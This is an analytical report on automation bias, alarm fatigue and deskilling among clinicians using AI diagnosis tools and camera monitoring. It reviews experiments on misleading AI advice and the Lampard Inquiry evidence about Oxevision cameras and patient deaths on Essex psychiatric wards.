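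Researchers also need to measure the in-person care that the system displaces. They could count bedside visits and nursing observations, and time how long staff spend with patients, using records independent of the cameras. Donnelly and Christodoulou also recommend looking at patients' experience, staff workload and therapeutic relationships. Without these measures, researchers could find fewer falls and lower costs without noticing that patients went without other help they needed. They should analyse patients who refuse monitoring with the rest of their ward, because hospitals that buy the system will have such patients too.

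## How does automation bias mislead clinicians?

Automation bias can make clinicians act on a system's output when it is wrong, or miss a problem because the system has not flagged it. In experiments on diagnosis, wrong AI output made doctors considerably less accurate, including experienced doctors and those trained to use AI. None of those experiments tested ward monitoring, where the greater danger is probably that a nurse does not check on a patient because there has been no alert.

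### Omission and commission errors

An omission error is a failure to notice or act on a problem because the system gave no alert. For example, the software may fail to recognise that a confused patient is sliding slowly off the edge of his bed. The nurse usually looks in at about two o'clock, but she is behind with her work and has had no alert, so she waits until three, and the patient may spend an hour on the floor.

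A clinician makes a commission error by acting on wrong output despite available evidence against it. For example, a nurse might record a camera's breathing rate of 16 and move on, even though the patient is visibly gasping. Going to check on a patient after a false alert is not a commission error, because the nurse has no evidence against the alert until she sees the patient.

Fall detectors mainly create a risk of omission errors, because a nurse who gets no alert when a patient falls has no reason to go and look. A false alert takes her only a minute or two to check. Cameras that measure vital signs can cause both omission and commission errors, because a falsely normal reading may end up in the patient's record and lead the nurse to skip a manual check.

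Commission errors also occur with older technology. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians caught the mistake in three-quarters of cases but accepted it in the rest, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. The study examined how clinicians interpret heart tracings, not how they monitor patients on a ward.

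### Why staff can trust silence and ignore alerts

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, distinguish compliance, which means acting when the system gives an alert, from reliance, which means relaxing when it gives none. A nurse who runs to every alert but never looks into a room without one shows high compliance and high reliance, though a person can show one without the other.

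In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones using an imperfect collision warning, prone either to misses or to false alarms. People complied more with the miss-prone warning and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one. Their trust ratings dropped by similar amounts with both, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the difference in behaviour.

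This behaviour is partly reasonable. If a system alerts at the slightest movement, each alert means little, but silence is good evidence that the patient is lying still. If it alerts only when it is almost certain, each alert deserves an immediate response, but silence is much weaker evidence that the patient is still. When a ward lowers its alert threshold, nurses may therefore respond more slowly to each alert and check quiet rooms less often.

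Raising the threshold should have the opposite effect, but only if staff notice the additional misses. Jackson and colleagues made misses and false alarms equally noticeable in their experiment, whereas on a ward misses are harder to notice. A nurse sees every false alert she answers, but she learns of a missed event only if somebody finds the patient in trouble or looks at the video later.

Missed falls are also too rare for staff to judge the system by experience. The illustrative 30-patient ward used earlier has a fall about every 26 days and gets about 43 false alerts a day. Even if the software missed half of all falls, a missed fall would occur only about once every 51 days, and staff would get about 2,200 false alerts in that time. A nurse who worked a quarter of the shifts would be on duty for a missed fall about once every seven months. She could easily conclude that the system is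 oversensitive but never misses a fall.

Alarm fatigue and automation complacency can therefore occur on the same ward, or even in the same nurse. She may delay answering a third alert from one room because the first two came from a rumpled blanket, and also skip checking the room next door because it has been quiet all night. Staff can become so tired of alerts that they mute them, as happened with an alert in Essex. Yet the drone experiment suggests that people who get frequent false alarms can also rely more on the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

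### How a good record and a busy shift weaken checking

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones, and may become less vigilant over time if errors are rare. In their review of automation complacency in healthcare, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe it as partly "learned carelessness". Each time a nurse skips a check and nothing happens, skipping the next one seems a little safer.

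For this reason, experience does not necessarily protect people. An experienced nurse is better at recognizing a deteriorating patient, but she may also have had more time to learn that the system is usually right. Janhonen and colleagues conclude that experts are no better protected from complacency than amateurs, though the mammography experiment described below found that experience gave some protection against wrong advice.

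AHRQ says that people are particularly likely to rely too much on automation when they are short of time or have a lot to do. A nurse who is behind has to skip something, and a room that the camera is watching seems the safest to skip. AHRQ also notes the irony that clinicians may have to review AI output less carefully to get the reduction in mental effort for which hospitals introduced it. A monitoring system bought to relieve busy nurses will therefore often be in use when nurses are least likely to check it.

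*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, looks at how a system's technical design and the organisation that uses it can contribute to automation bias, alongside individual users such as nurses. For example, if a hospital removes a night nurse because it has installed cameras, the remaining staff may have to rely on the system whether they trust it or not.

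People are also poor judges of how much automation affects them. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 randomised crossover study in which AI made clinicians more accurate and efficient overall, but its misleading effect was associated with nearly half of the errors they made while using it. Those interviewed denied that the AI had misled them. Similarly, in a flight simulation by the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, USAARL, aviators' reports of trust were not enough to predict how they used automation. A hospital that wants to know whether nurses rely too much on its cameras should therefore record what they do, because a survey may miss the problem.

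Many laboratory experiments may understate complacency. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025), a presentation of NASA-supported research, describes the error rates of around 30% in previous experiments as unrealistically high. Someone who sees a system fail that often has much more reason to stay alert than a nurse whose system has been silent through hundreds of uneventful nights.

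### When relying on the system cancels out the second check

Human checks and software can work well together, but only if people keep checking when the software raises no alert. In a hypothetical ward, nurses alone miss 30% of dangerous events, and the system misses 10%.

If nurses and the system check independently, both miss an event 3% of the time (0.30 × 0.10). If nurses look only when they get an alert, the ward misses the same 10% as the system. This is still better than the 30% that nurses miss alone, and the hospital may be satisfied. But if the nurses had kept checking as before, they would have caught seven out of every ten events the system missed.

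The system will not work equally well for everyone. It might miss 5% of events for six patients in seven and 40% for the seventh, which also gives an average of 10%. The seventh might be frail and move very slowly, or sleep under a heavy blanket. For such patients, relying on the system is worse than having no system, because the nurses alone would have missed only 30%.

| How the ward works | Events missed, on average | Events missed for patients on whom the system misses 40% |
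|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 30% | 30% |
| Nurses and system check independently | 3% | 12% |
| Nurses look only after an alert and answer every one | 10% | 40% |
| Nurses look only after an alert and answer half | 55% | 70% |

The last row combines complacency with alarm fatigue. The system flags 90% of events and nurses respond to half of those alerts, so they catch only 45%. A 50% response rate is plausible, since Harerimana and Mchunu cite about the same figure for wards without a dedicated observer. On these assumptions, patients are worse off when nurses use a detector with 90% sensitivity than when nurses work without the technology.

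Most nurses would probably not stop checking altogether. If they checked less often or less carefully, and missed 60% of the events that the system did not flag, the ward would miss 6% of all events on average. That is twice as many as with fully independent checks, but far fewer than without the system.

The 3% figure is also optimistic because it assumes that nurses and software miss different events. A dark room or a blanket may hide a problem from both. If nurses missed every event that the system missed, the ward would miss 10% even if the nurses never relaxed. A second check helps most when it works differently from the first, such as when a nurse listens to a patient's breathing or asks how he feels.

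### What happens when the AI is wrong?

Researchers have mostly studied automation bias by giving clinicians wrong advice and measuring how often they follow it. These experiments therefore cover commission errors more than omission errors.

One of the larger studies, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without AI and six with it. The AI was a standard model in three of the six and a systematically biased one in the other three. Half of the participants also saw explanations of the AI's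 output.

Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray influenced the model. With a biased model, the heatmaps highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in an elderly patient, which gave an attentive clinician a clue that the model was unreliable.

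| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | 75.9% |
| Standard AI with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased AI reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, nearly four times the gain from the standard AI. On these figures, a tool that was biased in more than about one case in five would do more harm than good. The explanations recovered only about two points of the loss, and that recovery could easily be due to chance. The clinicians had time to study each case on paper, and the experiment did not test ward monitoring.

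Radiologists are vulnerable too, even though interpreting images is their job. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. They assigned each mammogram to a standard category based on how suspicious it looked, and they saw a category that they believed a new AI product had suggested. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

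Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience reduced the effect considerably, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they think comes from AI, not how well a real product works. It also did not involve monitoring patients.

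Wrong advice is especially harmful if it always affects the same kind of case. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes a laboratory experiment in which people classified simulated tissue samples with advice from a fictitious AI. The advice was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mix of dark and light cells. Participants could see the cells, so they could have recognised the wrong advice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute cite 2023 research by Vicente and Matute among studies that suggest people correct too few of an AI's mistakes. A fall detector that repeatedly misses one frail patient's falls would make the same sort of systematic error, though the experiment did not test ward monitoring.

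### Why doctors kept trusting a useless classifier

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from experience when an AI is wrong, using two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

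In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others.

In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. Their ratings averaged 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups, although the correct rating was 0. They missed both that the labels were wrong and that the drug was useless.

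The way the physicians used the drug may help explain this. To find out whether a drug works, a doctor has to compare patients who get it with patients who do not. In the first experiment, the physicians followed the labels and left an average of only about three of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated, so they had little comparison that could have shown the labels were wrong.

The same thing could happen on a monitored ward. A nurse who checks patients only after an alert will rarely find out what the system misses, so her trust that patients are fine when there is no alert will seem justified. Vinas and colleagues did not study ward monitoring.

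The experiments also have limits as a test of medical judgement. The disease was invented, so the physicians could not use their own knowledge, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Doctors who normally work with tested guidelines might reasonably defer to a classification in that situation. This excuses giving the drug according to the labels more than it excuses misjudging the drug's effect after 60 patients. In the first experiment, physicians with a more positive attitude to AI were no more likely than the others to follow the labels, which is further evidence that stated opinions are a poor guide to behaviour.

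### Trained physicians and wrong advice from ChatGPT

Training in the use of AI did not protect physicians from the effects of wrong AI advice in a trial in Pakistan. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside conventional resources. One group received unaltered advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

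Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the answers on the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The group given correct advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice containing errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with correct advice and 76.1% with the errors.

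The effect was probably larger on the cases with wrong advice, because the 14-point loss is an average over all six cases and the second group received correct advice on three of them. If the errors did not affect the answers to those three, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

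Every participant in the trial had taken the training course, so the trial cannot show whether the course reduced automation bias, only that some bias remained afterwards. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since tested behavioural nudges as an additional safeguard. The trial used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but this matters little because the researchers inserted the errors deliberately. Like the other diagnosis experiments, the trial did not test ward monitoring.

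### Is it automation bias or just wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who reads a misleading referral letter will probably also make more mistakes, and few people would call that automation bias. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify*, treats a bigger gap between the two groups' scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. But both groups believed their advice came from ChatGPT, and the only difference was whether it was correct. The gap therefore measures how much harm the errors did, and cannot show whether the physicians would have been more sceptical of the same errors from another source.

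To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give two groups of doctors the same wrong advice, telling one group that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a colleague or an established test. If both groups did equally badly, the advice itself would explain the harm. If the AI group did worse, believing that the advice came from an AI would have added to the harm. A third group with no advice would show how many mistakes doctors make on their own.

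Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, used most of this design for a different purpose. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection and recorded their decisions before and after a diagnostic signal. Some saw the signal presented as an AI prediction, and others saw it as a dipstick test result of the same accuracy. Repeating the experiment with deliberately wrong signals would test the objection directly, but only for diagnosis, not ward monitoring.

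The evidence is mixed on whether automation itself makes people more likely to be misled. In a 1992 flight-simulator experiment, 75% of pilots shut down the engine that was not on fire when an automated checklist told them to, compared with 25% of pilots who used a traditional checklist. This suggests that automation can add to the effect of a misleading situation, although the two checklists may have differed in other ways. In an earlier version of their drug experiment, Vinas and colleagues gave ordinary internet users a classification that was not explicitly described as AI. Those participants also followed the worthless labels, so a label may mislead people whatever its source. However, the two versions of the experiment involved different kinds of people, so comparing them cannot show whether mentioning AI made any difference.

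The objection is a good reason not to treat the 14 points as a measure of automation bias, but the result still isn't reassuring, since a wrong diagnosis harms the patient whatever caused it. The cause does affect what hospitals should do. If doctors trust AI more than they would trust a colleague, a hospital could try to correct that excess trust, but if plausible errors are misleading them, reducing the errors and giving doctors independent evidence would help more.

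To study omission errors, researchers would have to compare how often nurses check patients without a prompt when the system is on and when it is off. Fewer unprompted checks with the system on would show reliance, whether or not nurses trust software more than they trust people.

### Can clinicians lose skills when they use AI?

Wrong advice causes harm while the system is in use, but loss of skill, or deskilling, appears when people have to work without the system after becoming used to it. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible polyps on the screen. These studies did not test ward monitoring.

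*Augmentation or erosion* discusses a 2025 Polish study of endoscopists who began using AI in colonoscopies. Before they began, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After they had grown used to AI, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies they did without it. This large drop could mean that the doctors had become less attentive or less practised. But the study compared different patients at different times, so a change in patients or working conditions may also have contributed.

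A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

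| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Afterwards, they had not lost skill or clearly gained any. Their average detection rate was higher than before they had AI, but this was because the doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few of the examinations in the last phase. The difference disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. Among the experienced doctors, AI made no significant difference at any stage.

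The trial is too small to rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after AI compared with before was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after AI was removed. Most of the doctors used AI for only about 100 to 300 colonoscopies, and longer use could have a different effect.

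Evidence from colonoscopy can't establish how quickly nurses would lose the ability to recognise a patient who is about to fall or deteriorate. Losing that skill would matter because cameras regularly stop giving useful output, and nurses then have to manage without them. AHRQ also describes the generation effect, in which people remember information better if they produce it themselves. A nurse who counts a patient's breaths may therefore remember the rate, and how the patient looked, better than one who reads the number from a screen. New nurses are a particular concern because they may never acquire a skill if the system does the work from their first day.

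### How much do these experiments tell us about a night shift?

The diagnosis experiments are good evidence that clinicians on a ward will sometimes accept wrong output, and that neither experience nor a short course will fully prevent it. They cannot show how often this will happen on a night shift or how many patients it will harm. For example, nurses' accuracy may not fall by the same 11 or 14 percentage points when a monitoring system makes errors.

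The effect could be smaller or larger on a ward than in experiments with written cases, because the tasks differ. A nurse can often settle a doubtful alert by walking to the bedside, whereas a doctor with a written case has no patient to examine. The nurse also knows that a real person may get hurt, which may make her more careful. But a doctor in an experiment works on one case at a time and knows that somebody will score the answer, while a nurse on a night shift may be looking after a dozen patients and answering call bells, with nobody checking which rooms she has visited.

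The biggest difference from ward monitoring is that a doctor in these experiments sees a wrong suggestion and can reject it, while a nurse whose system has missed a fall has to decide to look without any prompt. The experiments on diagnosis hardly test this. The drone study is closer to ward monitoring in this respect than most of the medical studies, although its participants were not caring for patients.

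Monitoring systems also make errors at different rates from the AI in the experiments. That AI was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms and in half of one group's cases in the ChatGPT trial. A monitoring system may go for weeks without missing a fall, which gives clinicians more time to become complacent. But its false alerts may be far more frequent than any error in the experiments, so alarm fatigue could be the bigger problem on some wards.

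Two studies come closer to bedside conditions, though neither tested ward monitoring. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, accepted or rejected AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients in succession and rated their trust after each one. Researchers can therefore follow trust from case to case, but the recommendations concerned diagnosis and treatment, not alerts. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined mannequins in a simulated intensive care room, with an experimenter playing the bedside nurse, and prescribed treatment for sepsis after safe or unsafe AI advice. This setting is more realistic than a questionnaire, but the doctors again had explicit advice to judge.

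*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports less alarming evidence from a randomised trial with real patients in routine care. The researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments, but could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the analysis did not examine what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, and a doctor can follow bad advice without copying its wording. The trial also did not involve ward monitoring.

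Observational studies of nurses with real alarms, such as the study of pressure sensors on a British ward, are more directly relevant, even though they are not experiments. A nurse who does not answer an alert may distrust it, or she may be holding another patient upright in the shower. Researchers who counted only unanswered alerts would record both as the same failure, so they also need to know what else the nurse had to do then.

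## What happened when psychiatric wards in England used camera monitoring?

Psychiatric wards in England installed the Oxevision camera system to add to the checks that staff make in person, but some patients in Essex died while it was in use. In the best-documented case, that of a 16-year-old girl, someone had muted the monitor and staff had not checked on her adequately. The reported evidence does not establish that the cameras caused any of the deaths, or show whether staff trusted the system too much, had grown tired of its alerts, or were too few to make their checks. Elsewhere, one hospital trust has removed Oxevision from most of its wards, while another has it on nearly all of them.

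### What staff see on the screen

Oxevision uses an infrared-sensitive camera in the patient's bedroom. Each provider customises the alerts, according to *Campaign group Stop Oxevision gives evidence to Lampard Inquiry* (2025), an article by the campaign's lawyers, Bindmans. The manufacturer, Oxehealth (now LIO), demonstrated the system to journalists for Channel 4 News' *Why cameras in mental health bedrooms are under scrutiny*. A screen showed the patients' beds in green, yellow or red, depending on the alert. When staff select a patient, a video appears for 15 seconds and the software measures pulse and breathing.

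Staff can see from the video that a sleeping patient is alive, because she takes roughly four breaths in 15 seconds, but they can tell much less about how she feels. In Channel 4 News' *The mental health patients being monitored by controversial camera system*, Priya Singh, a solicitor for bereaved families, objects that seeing a patient move around is not enough, and that somebody must go in and ask whether she is distressed or wants help.

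LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients to be examined* reports that half of England's mental health trusts have used the system, according to data submitted to the Essex inquiry, while Singh's interviewer gives 40%. Both could be right if the lower figure leaves out trusts that have stopped using it. Neither figure shows how many patients the cameras monitor, because a trust may have cameras in one room or in hundreds.

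### What staff still had to do in person

Jill Archibald, a consultant mental health nurse who has worked on a ward with a vision-based system since 2023, gave expert evidence to the Lampard Inquiry (2026) on 22 July. She distinguished observation, which shows where a patient was at a particular time, from engagement, through which staff learn how the patient is. A camera can help with observation, but engagement requires a person. If a patient is not eating, for example, someone has to help her to eat.

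England has no single compulsory set of observation levels, although Archibald said that most trusts follow similar principles. The inquiry's lawyer took her through four levels in national guidance:

| Level | Usual reason | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level intermittent | The minimum for most or all patients | Check every 30 to 60 minutes |
| High-level intermittent | Risk of violence or aggression, but not immediate | Check every 15 to 30 minutes |
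| Continuous | Immediate threat | One person keeps the patient within eyesight or arm's length |
| Multi-professional continuous | Highest risk of harm to self or others | Two or three people keep the patient in sight, at least one of them within arm's length |

Observing patients takes a lot of staff time. Archibald's ward has 18 beds. If every patient were on the lowest level of observation, staff would have to make 18 to 36 checks an hour. If six of those patients moved up one level, that would rise to between 24 and 48. A patient on continuous observation takes up all of one staff member's time. On a busy night, a screen that shows pulse and breathing is a tempting substitute for these checks, even where the ward's policy forbids it.

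Intermittent checks also leave long gaps. With 30 minutes between checks, an emergency that begins at a random moment goes unnoticed for 15 minutes on average. The delay can be longer if a patient who plans to harm herself knows when the next check is due. Archibald said that in about the last eight years wards have moved away from checking at exact intervals because patients could predict when they would be alone. An alert between checks could shorten the delay considerably, and this is the strongest reason for installing the cameras.

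However, spending time alone can also help a patient recover. Archibald described how someone who struggles to stay safe may first manage 15 minutes between checks, then 30, then longer. Continuous filming could undermine that progress if the patient feels that nobody trusts her to be alone. In-person observation has drawbacks too, because patients on the higher levels have so little privacy that they tend to neglect washing and other personal care.

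### The deaths in Essex

Estimates of how many deaths involved Oxevision depend on what counts as involvement. Channel 4 News reports that the inquiry has heard of four people whose inquests mentioned the system. UA.News' *Families call for ban on cameras in England's psychiatric wards*, which summarises a Guardian article, says five patients at Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust died by suicide or in unexpected circumstances over two years while the system was monitoring them. Archibald's report to the inquiry discusses 14 deaths, but that is not a count of deaths under camera monitoring, because the report covers observation and engagement as well as technology.

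These numbers don't show whether Oxevision made death more or less likely. Psychiatric wards care for many people at high risk of suicide, and some would probably have died with or without a camera. A fair comparison would need the number of patients the system monitored and the death rate among similar patients elsewhere.

Elise Sebastian was 16 when she died in 2021. Channel 4 News reports a finding that staff did not check on her adequately and that someone had muted her Oxevision monitor, but does not say who made the finding. The Essex trust apologised for failings in her care and said an independent review was under way. UA.News attributes the muting to staff and describes it as silencing an alarm. Neither account identifies who muted the monitor or says which checks staff missed or how late they were.

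It matters whether someone muted the monitor in advance or silenced an alarm that was already sounding. If the monitor was already muted, colleagues may have heard nothing and assumed that nothing was wrong. If someone silenced a sounding alarm, the system had worked and at least one person had a chance to respond. An alert log, the staff rota and the ward's observation record could together show which happened, provided that the trust kept all three and staff filled in the observation record honestly.

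Sophie Alderman killed herself in August 2022, aged 27, while she was a patient at Rochford Hospital, where Oxevision monitored her. She had a history of serious mental illness and self-harm. In her evidence to the inquiry, her mother, Tammy Smith, called Oxevision unsafe and partly blamed it for Sophie's paranoia. She also said that there is no clear record that Sophie understood the camera or consented to it, and that Oxevision's "alert function failed to protect her when it mattered most". LBC does not report an inquest finding or an admission by the trust that would confirm the family's allegations.

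The claim about the alert could mean that the software detected nothing, that the trust had chosen settings that did not cover what happened, or that staff received an alert and did not act on it. Each possibility would divide responsibility differently among the manufacturer, the trust and the staff.

A senior executive at the Essex trust admitted to the inquiry that staff may have misused the monitoring systems, and the trust apologised and promised better training, according to the trade publication Pharmacy.biz. Peter Mant, a lawyer who represents more than 70 families, argues that improper use contributed significantly to harm and in some cases to deaths. The trust's admission makes his argument more plausible, but it does not establish what caused any particular death.

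### Three explanations for the missed checks

Staff may have checked patients less because the lack of alerts reassured them, an effect known as automation complacency. Mant told the inquiry that remote monitoring too often replaced direct observation, which fits this explanation. But his submission describes only what staff did, and a nurse can skip a check without believing that the camera is reliable. The muted monitor is also some evidence against complacency, since anyone who relied on the alerts would have had good reason to leave the sound on. Complacency could still have affected colleagues who did not know the monitor was muted. To test this explanation, investigators would need to ask staff what they thought the system would catch.

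Another possibility is alarm fatigue. Staff may have muted the monitor because they had answered too many alerts that turned out to be false or unimportant. But they may also have muted it because they were on their way to the patient, or thought a colleague was. Dozens of false alerts in the preceding hours would point to alarm fatigue, whereas one or two would suggest something else, such as poor training or a misunderstanding between colleagues.

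At least one trust had foreseen that staff might fail to respond. According to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence*, the North East London trust assessed the safety of Oxevision in 2021, after a pilot. Among the risks it listed was that a patient might be in a dangerous place or doing something dangerous and the user might not act. The trust considered this risk acceptable, along with wrong data on the screen and tampering with the sensor, and concluded that there were no high-level risks.

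The remaining explanation is that wards were short of staff and used the cameras in place of observation. Archibald, the nursing expert, agreed that what happens on a trust's wards can differ from its policy. She wrote in her report that growing demand, staff shortages, very ill patients and temporary staff who do not know the ward make it increasingly difficult to carry out observations properly. A temporary nurse may also not know what an alert means or which patients the system is monitoring.

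But short-staffed wards can miss checks with or without cameras. Testing whether the cameras made this worse would require comparing observation records from before and after installation, preferably alongside records from similar wards without the system. If checks became less frequent only on the wards with cameras, staff were probably relying on the cameras in place of checks, while a decline on all the wards would suggest that staffing was more to blame.

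The available evidence best supports staff shortages as the general cause, and the muted monitor is the clearest specific failure. Excessive trust is plausible but the least well documented. All three could happen on one shift. For example, two nurses with too many patients might use the screen to decide whom to visit, then mute it because the alerts keep interrupting them.

### How consent and distress affect safety

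A camera can make a patient harder to observe if she tries to avoid it. A mental health worker whom Channel 4 News calls Loretta raised concerns about Oxevision at her workplace and later became a patient herself. She says staff used the system in her care even though she had refused consent. She was so distressed that she dragged her mattress into the bathroom, the only place without a camera, and slept there while the shower came on every couple of hours. This is one person's account, but it shows how filming a patient against her will could also damage her trust in the hospital.

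Distress can also make a patient's illness worse. UA.News reports that the hearings were told Archibald had noted that cameras could intensify paranoia and that some patients shouted at the device. Someone who already fears being spied on has reason to find a camera in her bedroom frightening. Loretta's case and the allegations about Sophie Alderman do not show how common this is.

The cameras may also discourage patients from confiding in staff. In a 2000 survey of observation policies, which the inquiry's lawyer read to Archibald, Len Bowers and others described good relationships with patients as the foundation of safety, partly because they help patients to share suicidal thoughts. If a patient resents the camera and stops talking to the nurses, the nurses may not learn of suicidal thoughts that no sensor can detect. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens.

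NSUN, a network of people with experience of mental distress, argues that patients who feel reassured by the system often misunderstand or overestimate what it can do. A patient who believes that somebody is always watching might not call for help. But staff checks can disturb sleep, and some patients may reasonably prefer a silent camera to a nurse who opens the door every half hour. Oxford Health's evaluation found generally positive feedback from patients and staff, but the evaluation was limited in scope and hampered by the loss of some of the trust's clinical computer systems.

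Consent is difficult to judge on a locked ward, because a patient who depends on staff for permission to go outside may agree to a camera for fear of the consequences of refusing. The North East London trust's review found little evidence that its patients' consent was fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion.

### What other trusts told the inquiry

The inquiry heard witnesses from two other trusts, Leicestershire Partnership and Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, and received written evidence from four more. Some of these use Oxevision mainly in seclusion rooms, where staff isolate a patient whose behaviour endangers other people. Some also have it in section 136 suites, to which the police bring people in a mental health crisis. The Lampard Inquiry summarises the written evidence:

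| Trust | Where it uses Oxevision | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| North East London | Seclusion rooms and section 136 suites, after removal from most wards | On by default in these rooms |
| Oxford Health | 25 of 26 mental health wards, counting one due to get it in June 2026 | Required, but clinicians can override a patient who lacks capacity if they judge it in her best interests |
| East London | Seclusion areas on 13 wards | Not always sought, and a patient cannot opt out unless clinicians agree |
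| South London and Maudsley | None since 2022 | Not sought when the system was in use |

The North East London trust went furthest in reversing its decision. It installed camera monitoring in a seclusion suite in June 2021 and in the bedrooms on 13 more wards between March 2023 and mid-2024. Under its procedure, the system was a "safety net" between required observations, which staff were to continue as usual. The procedure did not require consent at first, but version 38, in place by October 2023, kept bedroom cameras off by default and required patients to opt in.

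The 38 versions averaged more than one a month, though many may have been only drafts. Mant told the inquiry that staff, patients and managers were confused about the rules for using Oxevision. He was not speaking specifically about North East London, but such frequent changes could easily cause that confusion.

In 2025 the trust was considering a new four-year contract and asked an internal group to review the system first. In July the group recommended ending the use of Oxevision in all bedrooms and phasing it out in seclusion rooms and section 136 suites. It found insufficient evidence that the system achieved its intended results, legitimate concerns about its effect on therapeutic and personalised care, and significant concerns about safety. It also found that the system could subject vulnerable people to further restriction and harm.

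This review carries some weight because the trust had used the system for several years and had already paid to install it. But insufficient evidence of benefit does not prove that the system fails, and the inquiry's summary gives no figures for incidents before and after installation. The trust also did not follow all of the recommendations. A January 2026 paper on monitoring vital signs in seclusion and section 136 rooms recommended keeping Oxevision there with stronger governance.

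The trust's final position is defensible because cameras serve different purposes in seclusion rooms and bedrooms. Staff may be unable to enter a seclusion room to count a patient's breaths without risking injury, and a camera can measure breathing while the door stays closed. In a bedroom, the main danger may be suicide, which staff are more likely to recognise by talking to the patient than by measuring their pulse. However, patients in seclusion are often the least able to agree or object to a camera. East London's director of nursing said that they are frequently too unwell or distressed to discuss consent, and that asking every time could delay safety checks.

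The East London trust supports the technology but limits it to spot checks of pulse and breathing, and says that it does not replace ordinary observation. Even with this narrow use, the trust still described an "ongoing need to guard against substitution for in-person observation" in its evidence.

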